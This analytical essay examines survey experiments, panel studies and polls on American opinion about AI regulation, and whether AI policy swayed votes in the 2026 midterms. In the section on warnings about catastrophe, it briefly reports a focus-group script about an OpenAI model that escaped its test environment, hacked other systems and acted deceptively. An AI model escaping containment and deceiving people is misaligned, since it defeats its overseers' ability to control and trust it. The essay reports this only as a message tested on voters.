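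The survey's design may partly explain the odd finding that a speech in praise of AI made people want to constrain technology companies. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up at that point. The comparison group had no such questions. Those who continued may have been more patient than the comparison group, and ticked more policies for that reason. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups by age, gender, education, income and employment and got similar results, but this doesn't fully correct for differences in patience.

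Comparing the two speeches avoids most of this problem, because both groups had to pass the questions. Demand for intervention was 9.3 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one (6.7 + 2.6). This is good evidence that what a politician says about AI can affect opinion, at least for a few minutes.

### Did politicising AI put people off acting?

Battiston and colleagues found that fewer people were willing to sign a petition after two of the speeches, and concluded that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for a pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech mainly reduced support for an optimistic one. But the pessimistic speech had no clear effect, so the conclusion is too broad even for this experiment.

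Willingness to sign a petition was also a poor predictor of signing one. Across all the groups, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the speeches, so we don't know whether any speech changed the number of people who signed.

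The events of 2026 count against the broad version of the claim, because opponents of data centres collected enough signatures to force dozens of local votes despite political argument about the issue. But those petitions could stop a particular building, while the experiment's petitions concerned a distant national policy. Neighbours may also be better at collecting signatures than a survey company.

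AI also became a more prominent national issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) credited industry-backed groups with making it more visible to voters, though this was a reporter's judgment, not a measurement. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Battiston and colleagues may therefore have been right that politicians had little to gain from AI in 2024, but that finding may not hold in later elections.

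### Articles about benefits and risks

Another American experiment, in May 2024, used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One group of 829 people read about AI's benefits, 877 read about its risks, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. All three groups then gave their views on seven-point scales.

The article on risks made people 0.80 points more negative about how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, and the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article on risks had twice the effect, which may help explain how concern could grow while much of the coverage was favourable.

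Views on regulation changed much less. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no significant effect. People can become much more pessimistic about AI without wanting much more regulation, perhaps because they already wanted it or doubt that the government would do it well. The article on risks also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, so warnings about AI can affect opinion on other subjects.

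The experiment can't show which argument worked, because each article contained several. It also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group faced no such test. But these articles had much clearer effects than the single sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested in 2021. In that experiment, support for developing AI was 58% with no argument, 59% after a positive sentence, and 55% after a negative one that mentioned the end of humanity.

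### Warnings about catastrophe

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five headlines about threats to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines.

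In the two experiments that measured this, headlines on existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One experiment found weak evidence that they made people see those harms as less serious, but a larger one found no such effect. Whichever headlines they saw, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

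Longer texts may have broader effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views on AI before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their overall views on whether AI would replace human workers showed no sign of change. The study had no comparison group for these before-and-after changes, so some of them could have come from answering similar questions twice.

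The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners who want a law requiring safety tests. A reader who concludes that no test can make AI safe might want development stopped instead, or might see no point in the law.

The main part of the same study, with 718 other participants, compared articles that described AI in human terms with edited versions that didn't. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes a computer as "thinking".

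### Jobs, children and a real incident

Campaigners often want to know which message to use. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters, and messages about existential risk did worst.

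This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changed an opinion. A parent who already wants AI regulated may choose a message about children because she agrees with it. A message about extinction might rank last and still persuade more people who had never thought about the subject. Trippenbach and most of the other researchers worked for organisations that wanted to mobilise the public on AI risks. Their result is still useful, because campaigners concerned about extinction are unlikely to have wanted the extinction message to come last.

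Even a popular message about jobs may not lead people to demand a law. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

Warnings about catastrophe may work better when they describe something that has happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions to messages as they listened. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

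For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The comparison is rough, because the script also changed in other ways and Engagious gave no figures. But it fits the idea that people need an example before they take an unfamiliar danger seriously.

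The July participants supported six policies, including safety tests and incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also reacted better to specific measures than to "more regulation". So campaigners may be able to win support for safety rules without convincing voters that AI could destroy humanity.

### What advertising does

Both the AI industry and its critics have paid for political messages, but no published study seems to have measured how either side's advertisements changed opinion on AI. Many of the advertisements were not designed to change it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an AI industry super PAC network ran an advertisement praising a Republican congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. An advertisement like that could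 help elect an opponent of regulation without changing anyone's view of it.

Issue advertisements are more relevant. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans by Build American AI, an offshoot of the same network, to promote federal rather than state regulation. To measure the effect, the group could run its advertisements in a randomly chosen half of suitable areas and survey voters in all of them. If the group chose the areas itself, the comparison would be misleading, since it might pick places where voters were already changing their minds.

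AI groups may have private test results. Hewitt (2024) reports that the testing company Swayable ran advertising experiments in support of Democratic candidates in 20 of the 36 closest House races of 2022, and in all the closest Senate races of 2020 and 2022. Campaigns have little reason to publish such tests while the results are still useful to them, and AI groups may feel the same.

Blue Rose Research, which works for Democrats, has published a summary of its tests of more than 1,000 videos. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But the firm measured support for a party, not for AI regulation. Its sample video also promised a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have liked those promises more than anything the video said about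 AI.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all these experiments measured opinion within minutes of a single message that participants had been paid to read. Outside an experiment, voters can scroll past an article, and they often hear the opposite argument the same day. Battiston and colleagues' balanced speech raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, close to the sum of the effects of the pessimistic and optimistic speeches (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). This suggests that optimistic messages could partly offset the effect of pessimistic ones. However, the close match may be luck, and hearing one politician weigh both sides is not the same as hearing two opponents attack each other.

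Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. By then, the speeches had no detectable effect on demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about five points, so as much as three-quarters of the pessimistic speech's effect could have remained undetected. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also drawn people's attention to other issues.

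The effects of real advertising can fade even faster. In 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw worked with the Texas governor's campaign to randomise where and when its television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect mostly disappeared within a week or two.

Campaigns repeat their messages because the effects fade. If a weekly advertisement raises support for a law by 2 points, and half of any effect fades each week, support will climb towards 4 points above its starting level while the campaign continues (2 / (1 − 0.5)). Four weeks after the last advertisement, only about a quarter of a point will be left. Surveys taken just before an election and a month later could therefore give different impressions of what voters want.

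Battiston and colleagues note that new information may last longer than a reminder of something people already knew. Someone who learns that an AI model has hacked another company may remember it long after forgetting a politician's speech about the future of work. Engagious could test this by questioning its August participants again, along with similar people who never heard about the incident.

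## How to check whether preferences are stable and informed

The share of Americans who want more AI regulation hardly changes from one poll to the next, even though a politician's speech about AI can change people's answers for a few minutes. The share may be steady because most people know what they want, or because many people change their answers between polls and the changes cancel out.

### A steady average can hide unsteady people

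Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether AI needs stricter rules, and asks the same 100 again four months later. 45 firmly want stricter rules and 15 are firmly against them. The other 40 have no opinion and pick yes or no at random each time. In the first poll, 20 of those 40 say yes, so the pollster reports 65% support (45 + 20). The second poll also gives 65%, but some of the people without an opinion have switched from yes to no, and an equal number have switched from no to yes.

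| | Yes in the second poll | No in the second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first poll | 55 | 10 |
| No in the first poll | 10 | 25 |

Twenty people switched, ten in each direction. Of the 65 supporters in each poll, 20 had no opinion at all.

Real changes of mind can cancel out too. Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center surveys. If the two parties were the same size, their combined figure would have fallen by only two points.

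### Converse's finding and Achen's reply

Survey researchers had noticed by the 1940s that many people change their answers when asked the same question again, but the political scientist Philip Converse drew a more radical conclusion from this in 1964. He used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

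Converse compared the answers voters gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did, which would not have happened if they had been gradually changing their minds. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the answers almost perfectly fitted a public made up of two groups, one that never changed its mind and one that answered at random. Less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. Converse concluded that many survey answers were "non-attitudes", made up on the spot.

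He found, however, that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. A parent who worries about chatbots may therefore have a firm opinion on child safety rules but none on preemption.

In the best-known reply, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. A voter who is asked whether "AI needs stricter rules" might think of children's chatbots in March and self-driving cars in July, and give different answers without having changed her mind about either. Achen estimated how much error such vagueness caused, applied the estimate to Converse's data, and concluded that this error explained nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public split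 into people with opinions and people without.

We can't use Converse's comparison of 1956 and 1958 to decide between the two accounts. If everyone has a fixed opinion and each interview adds some random error, old answers will also predict new ones as accurately as recent answers do.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people hold conflicting thoughts about an issue, rather than no opinion, and answer survey questions from whichever comes to mind. This seems likely to apply to AI. A review of 218 studies of opinion on AI from 2014 to 2023, published by Brookings, found that many people in the United States and the United Kingdom held mixed or even inconsistent views.

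*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) draws on 59 surveys, most of which asked people the same question with two answer options twice within minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% gave a different answer the second time. In a separate study with the same design and 9,472 respondents, nobody mentioned having seen a question twice. Better wording made no significant difference in four tests, and Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people make decisions, rather than to failings of the voters or the questions.

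Based on their result, if a fifth of people changed their answers about AI between spring and summer, that would be no more than we should expect on other subjects within a single survey.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

Researchers usually measure stability with the correlation between people's answers in two interviews. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer tells us nothing about the second. Unreliable answers lower it in a predictable way:

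observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion, and true stability is the correlation between the opinions themselves. Random error makes the answers in each interview more spread out, but the errors made in spring are unrelated to those made in summer, so they lower the correlation between the two sets of answers. Dividing the observed correlation by reliability corrects for this. If the observed correlation is 0.50 and reliability is 0.60, true stability is 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83, which means opinions changed much less than the answers suggested.

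Two interviews are not enough to measure a question's reliability, because a correlation of 0.50 between them could come entirely from unreliable answers or entirely from real changes in opinion. A third interview helps because the correlation between the first and third reflects two periods of change but is reduced by unreliability only once. If the correlation is 0.50 between each interview and the next, and 0.42 between the first and third, reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.42, or about 0.60, assuming the question is equally reliable each time. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that studies with three and five interviews suggest that almost all switching is random.

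The correction counts random answers from people with no opinion as measurement error, a weakness that matters for the argument between Converse and Achen. In the example of 100 people, the correlation between the two polls is 0.56, and it would be the same between the first poll and a third. The formula would therefore put reliability at 0.56 and true stability at 1, even though 40 of the 100 have no opinion. A high corrected figure shows that opinions aren't drifting, but not that everyone has one.

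### Panels that ask about AI

Panel studies interview the same people more than once, and at least one measures preferences on AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February–March 2026 and again in June–July 2026. The table shows the results for each full sample, followed by the average change, in percentage points, among the people interviewed twice.

| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change in the same people | 95% interval |
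|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.9 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |

Only the change on data centres is clearly more than chance, and these are all net changes. If 65 people in 100 said "too little" in spring and 68 did in summer, as few as three people or as many as 67 could have changed their answers. A correlation between the spring and summer answers would narrow that range, but Annenberg's report gives none for the question on regulation. We know that overall demand for regulation was steady, but not how many individuals kept the same view.

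The report does give correlations for four other questions. They include 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for local data centres, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. So people's expectations about AI's impact on the country were about as consistent as their reports of their own AI use. The 0.64 may overstate that consistency, since it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because it leaves out those who weren't sure.

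If the data centre question had a reliability of 0.60, true stability would be about 0.92 (0.55 / 0.60). Stability could be that high even though this was the one opinion that changed, because a correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to each other. If everyone became somewhat more hostile to data centres, average opposition would rise and the correlation would stay high.

Another panel followed more than 1,500 American workers in early 2023, as part of a field experiment on AI-based decision making. The researchers first asked workers on an online job platform whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. They then offered the workers a paid task. They randomly told workers that an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned their task, and that they had or hadn't been judged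 suitable for the better-paid one. In fact, everyone had the same task, which was to rate eight expert comments. These were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers for their policy views again.

Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and less diligent, but it didn't affect their views on policy. By contrast, workers who read comments about AI's benefits became 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read comments about its risks became 8 points less likely. Initial sceptics also responded to the positive comments. Views on using AI for parole and restraining order decisions hardly changed, perhaps because a mistake there could ruin someone's life.

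The experiment shows that evidence can change opinions on AI and that the change can last for several days. It is much weaker evidence about views on regulation, because its questions were about whether the government should use AI, not what the government should require of companies that build it. Someone might want an algorithm to choose where street lights go and also want strict safety tests for new models. The workers were also not a random sample of Americans, and only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out.

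A longer panel study has surveyed Americans six times about how they use and perceive AI. Its questionnaire, IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6*, screens out anyone who neither uses AI nor is open to using it, so even a full set of results would miss many of the people most likely to want AI restricted.

### What repeated polls show

Polls that draw a new sample each time can't show whether individuals changed their minds, but they cover a longer period. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, Pew found, and it was 52% in June 2026. Most of the increase had happened by 2023. Since then, AI systems have become far more capable and many more people have used them, but the overall figure has barely changed.

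People can become more optimistic about AI without wanting less regulation. Echelon Insights found that voters with a college degree became much more optimistic about AI after July 2023, and 52% came to think it would help humanity, compared with 28% who expected harm. It found no matching fall in support for regulation. The Change Research polls of 2025 and 2026 both found that majorities supported stricter rules even if they made America somewhat less competitive, although the two polls worded this trade-off differently.

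Other opinions moved a lot in 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) compared polls from December 2025 and September 2026. AI had become much less popular, and opposition to local data centres had jumped. The share naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled, though only to 16%. POLITICO's poll showed attitudes to data centres worsening in the first half of the year. More people also came to see them as a drain on resources, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), which describes the opposition as unique to the United States so far. Americans also grew more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over roughly the same period, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

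### What people know about AI

A stable opinion can still rest on a mistake. In their 2024 survey in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston and colleagues offered a reward for correct answers to factual questions, including one about how systems such as ChatGPT work. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, over the other two options, a fixed set of rules and a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain.

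Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 33% correct answers. Unless many people skipped the question, the low score suggests that they had a wrong idea of how the technology works rather than no idea. Similarly, only about 12% came within five of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most people guessed too high. Such shared errors don't cancel out in a poll average, as random errors tend to.

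Voters may need technical facts to judge some policies, though not all. For example, someone who thinks chatbots follow fixed rules might expect a safety test to be as simple as checking those rules.

Battiston and colleagues also found a sign that some opinions on jobs are less firm than they look. When asked to estimate AI's effect on employment, 66% of people predicted a fall. When people described the effect of AI and automation in their own words, only 37% of the answers were pessimistic, and 30% were "don't know" or impossible to classify.

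People seem willing to admit ignorance on some topics. In Annenberg's spring survey, 30% were unsure how AI would affect competition with China, and 26% were unsure how it would affect household utility costs. In summer, only 7% were unsure about jobs. Opinions on trade-offs involving China may therefore be easier to change than opinions on work.

### Information can change worries more than policy views

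Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested what happens when people learn more. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 Americans and Germans aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. Some read that new digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, and that a study of 17 countries had found no change in working hours despite greater use of robots.

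The information reduced worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 44th. On average, it had no significant effect on support for redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment benefits or training. But that average combined opposite responses. After reading the text, people who already thought technology would make human work more valuable wanted less government help, while people who had expected little change wanted somewhat more. Pessimists didn't change their policy views, even though they worried less about unemployment.

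Arntz and colleagues could only speculate about the reasons. Some people who worry less may see less need for help. Others may have thought the problem too large for any policy to solve, and may support a policy once the problem looks manageable. So we can't assume that better-informed voters will agree more with each other, or that calming their fears will make them want less government action.

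The experiment is a limited guide to AI regulation because none of its policies restricted AI and the evidence people read was about industrial robots. Economists could reasonably disagree about how relevant that evidence is to today's AI, so we can't simply call the people who read it "informed" and everyone else ignorant. Arntz and colleagues questioned 2,225 of the Americans again four weeks later but couldn't establish whether the effect had lasted.

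### Simulating an informed public

Researchers can also estimate what a better-informed public would want without teaching anyone, a method the political scientist Scott Althaus used in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). They first survey people to test their knowledge and record their policy views. They then use a statistical model to estimate how views vary with knowledge within different groups, such as men and women or rich and poor. Finally, they set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum in the model, leave other characteristics unchanged, and estimate what the public would want.

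The result can differ from the views of people who are already well informed. In the invented example below, half the population are manual workers and half are professionals.

| | Share well informed | Well-informed people who want strict AI rules | Others who want them | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 10% | 80% | 60% | 62% |
| Professionals | 40% | 50% | 70% | 62% |

An ordinary poll would find 62% support for strict rules. If everyone were well informed, 80% of manual workers and 50% of professionals would want strict rules, and overall support would be 65%. But among people who are already well informed, support is only 56%, because four in five of them are professionals. An analyst who looked only at this group would wrongly conclude that knowledge makes the public less keen on regulation.

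The method assumes that knowledge causes the difference in views, and that uninformed manual workers would think like informed ones if they learned more. This is a strong assumption for AI, because people who like the technology are more likely to read about it, so their enthusiasm may explain their knowledge. The result also depends on the quiz, and might differ between a test of how language models work and a test of what current law requires.

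Nobody seems to have published such a simulation for AI regulation, though Battiston and colleagues collected some of the data for one. Annenberg's figures allow a much cruder guess. Among people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63% thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had never used it. The frequent users had also heard much more about AI. If everyone answered as the frequent users did, the summer figure would fall from 68% to 63%, still a clear majority. But people who use AI often don't necessarily understand it, and the comparison ignores all other differences between the two groups.

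### What happens when people discuss AI

A deliberative poll gives people the information and time that are only hypothetical in a simulation. Organisers survey a random sample, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss it in small groups and ask experts questions. The organisers then repeat the original survey. A comparison group that doesn't take part shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members, meets for longer and writes recommendations, so it may not measure how opinions changed.

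In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It mainly covered how chatbots should treat their users, so it provides little evidence about support for laws. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens in Belgium drew up recommendations on AI for the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Even a perfect random sample of 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

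No deliberative poll seems to report support for specific AI laws before and after discussion. Such a poll would be especially useful on preemption, where participants could hear arguments for one national rule and against waiting for Congress to write it.

### Which preferences hold

Support for more oversight has lasted even as the technology and people's hopes for it have changed. That is good evidence that the majority is real, but it may look more stable than it is because the question is vague. A voter who wanted rules on deepfakes in 2023 and rules on job losses in 2026 could answer "too little" both times. Answers also depend on what the government has already done, so they could change quickly if Congress passed a strong law.

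Opinion on data centres has moved much more. Many people seem to have learned about them and formed an opinion they hadn't had before. If people had been answering at random, they would have switched in both directions, but opposition in the Annenberg surveys rose in both parties and in all four age groups. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition fell from 18% to 16%.

Support for a remedy can also depend on its terms. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums on data centres softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. A voter who objected to those costs and that damage can change her answer in response to the commitments and still be consistent.

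Pollsters haven't repeated enough questions about most other remedies, such as safety tests or a tax on automation, to show whether support is stable. Non-attitudes seem most likely on preemption, since a third of Americans weren't sure whether Washington or the states should take the lead on AI. The Institute for Family Studies found three-to-one opposition to preemption in both June and November 2025. But as with the 100 people asked twice, the steady ratio doesn't show whether the same people were opposed each time.

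## How to tell whether AI policy changes votes

Most Americans want more oversight of AI, and in November 2026 voters took control of Congress away from the party of a president who had tried to block state AI laws. The result doesn't show whether AI policy changed votes, because people weigh dozens of issues when they choose a candidate and the ballot doesn't record which of them mattered.

### What must be true before an issue changes a vote

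An issue can change a voter's choice only if she has a view on it, gives it some weight and sees a difference between the candidates on it. It must also outweigh her other reasons for choosing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she prefers the Republican candidate by 5 points on everything except AI. The Democrat is closer to her on AI by 8 points, but she gives AI a weight of only 0.1, so it moves her 0.8 points towards the Democrat and she still votes Republican. In a primary between two Republicans, she might prefer one by only 0.5 points on everything except AI. If AI moved her 0.8 points towards the other, her vote would change.

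AI should therefore change more votes in primaries than in general elections, where most people nearly always support the same party. It should matter most in a ballot measure on a single question, because no other issue competes with it. That is how voters in dozens of towns could reject data centres by landslides and, on the same day, hardly think about AI when choosing a member of Congress.

An issue can also strengthen a choice without changing it. A lifelong Democrat might sincerely say that AI decided her vote, even though she would have voted for the same candidate anyway. To find the effect of AI policy on votes, we need to know how people would have voted if the candidates had agreed about AI, and exit polls can't measure that.

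### From 71% to 1%

In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. Mills quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, as saying that AI came last, at 1%.

Both figures could be accurate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 39% of voters wanted the Republicans to win the House. Since 71% wanted candidates who support stricter guardrails, and the two shares add up to 110%, at least 10% of voters wanted both. Some of them may have had a Republican candidate who supported stricter guardrails. The rest had to choose between the two, and most of them probably voted for their party.

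A poll question about whether you would prefer a candidate with a certain position leaves out everything else about the candidate, including their party. It also gives the candidate's position, which many voters never learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a third of the 71% think the candidates in their district differ on AI, which leaves 24% of the electorate. If one in 20 of these is undecided enough for AI to change their vote, that leaves 1.2%. If half of those already lean towards the candidate who supports guardrails, AI changes the votes of about 0.6% of the electorate, even though the 71% answered sincerely.

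Polls that ask people to rank issues come closer to measuring how much each issue matters to them. In a July survey of voters by Puck (2026), 2% chose AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second, compared with 29% and 16% for the cost of living. Respondents picked from a list, which can remind people of issues they would not have thought of. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew let registered voters say in their own words what they most wanted candidates to talk about, 29% gave an economic issue, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. Just before the election, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war.

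The largest survey of people who voted gives a similar ranking. The Associated Press questioned about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News reported on election day that about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

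### Why 1% may be too low

Cygnal's 1% would not include someone who lost a job to software and voted on the economy, or someone who blames data centres for his electricity bill and tells a pollster that prices decided his vote. AI may also have added to a general distrust of rich and powerful people. About half of voters in the AP poll said government corruption was crucial to their choice for Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Some of them may have been thinking of technology billionaires.

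We can't simply add these voters to the 1%, though, because nearly anything can be linked to the economy, and prices had been the leading complaint in American politics for years before most people had heard of data centres. Puck's pollsters asked people who chose political corruption what kind they had in mind. If pollsters also asked everyone who chose jobs or the cost of living what they had in mind, they could count how many mentioned AI unprompted.

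Even that would rely on the reasons people give, which they may work out after they have chosen. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that when an issue became prominent in a campaign, voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they first picked a politician and then adopted that politician's position. So if people who want AI regulated voted Democratic more often in 2026 than in 2024, we would still need to know whether they wanted regulation before they decided to vote Democratic.

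Studies from Europe show that technology can affect votes without being an election issue. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that in elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. These parties mostly campaigned on immigration and national identity. Using British data from 1997 to 2017, Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll found that workers who gained from digital technology became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government.

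Neither study is about AI, and neither shows that voters wanted technology regulated. But a Cygnal-style question would probably have missed both effects, since few of the affected voters would have said robots or computers drove their vote. There is little evidence on whether AI policy itself has decided votes outside the United States.

### Could voters see a difference between the parties?

Quinnipiac asked voters which party would do a better job on each of seven issues. The table shows the Democrats' lead over the Republicans and the share of voters who saw no difference or gave no opinion.

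| Issue | Democratic lead (points) | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 24 | 14% |
| Cost of living | 13 | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 13 | 29% |
| Corruption in government | 12 | 22% |
| International conflicts | 8 | 12% |
| The economy | 6 | 10% |
| Immigration | 3 | 9% |

The Democrats led on AI by 42% to 29%, a 13-point lead that almost matches their 12-point lead on the same poll's question about which party should control the House. Many people may have had no view of either party's AI policy and just named the party they liked. On health care, by contrast, the Democrats did much better than their general popularity would explain.

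Pew's result from July supports this reading. Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, and 51% said neither, the highest share for any of 12 issues. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. On AI, 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. Pew surveyed all adults, two months before Quinnipiac's poll, so opinion may have moved, but the format of the question probably matters more. Pew offered "neither" as an answer, whereas people in Quinnipiac's poll had to volunteer "no difference", and only 13% did.

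If half the country agrees with neither party on AI, many voters don't meet the third condition, however strongly they feel about the issue. Some campaigners tried to change that. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes two such groups. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over AI in four states. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a ban on superintelligence.

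El-Sayed won, but so did many other Democrats who said much less about AI, in a year when about four in ten voters told the AP that they meant their vote for Congress to oppose President Trump. To see whether his stance on AI helped, we could compare his share of the vote with that of other Democrats on the Michigan ballot. Even a large gap would have several possible explanations, because candidates for different offices face different opponents.

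### Experiments with invented candidates

A conjoint experiment with invented candidates can vary a candidate's position on AI independently of everything else, which an election can't. If candidates who want mandatory safety tests win 52% of their contests against candidates who don't, while Democrats win 90% of theirs among Democratic voters, we learn how much the safety tests matter compared with party.

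Results like these reflect both how many people hold a view and how much weight they give it. Suppose 85% of people want strict AI rules but care so little that they pick the candidate who supports them only 52% of the time. The other 15% care a lot and always pick the candidate who opposes them. The candidate who supports strict rules would then win 44% of contests (0.85 × 52). A poll would find 85% support for strict rules, and the experiment would correctly show that supporting them loses votes.

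*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, an experiment by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, examines how populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric about technological change at work affects support for candidates. This helps us judge whether politicians can turn anxiety about jobs into votes. It doesn't measure how much support a candidate gains by promising safety tests or opposing preemption, which would require an experiment that varies those promises.

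Such an experiment should also state each candidate's party, or any policy will look more important than it would on a real ballot. Even then, the result would show how people would vote if they all knew where the candidates stood on AI.

### $21.3 million on one candidate

The AI industry and its critics acted as if AI could matter in elections, and two networks of super PACs spent heavily on campaigns. Leading the Future, which wants lighter, national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit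 connected with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

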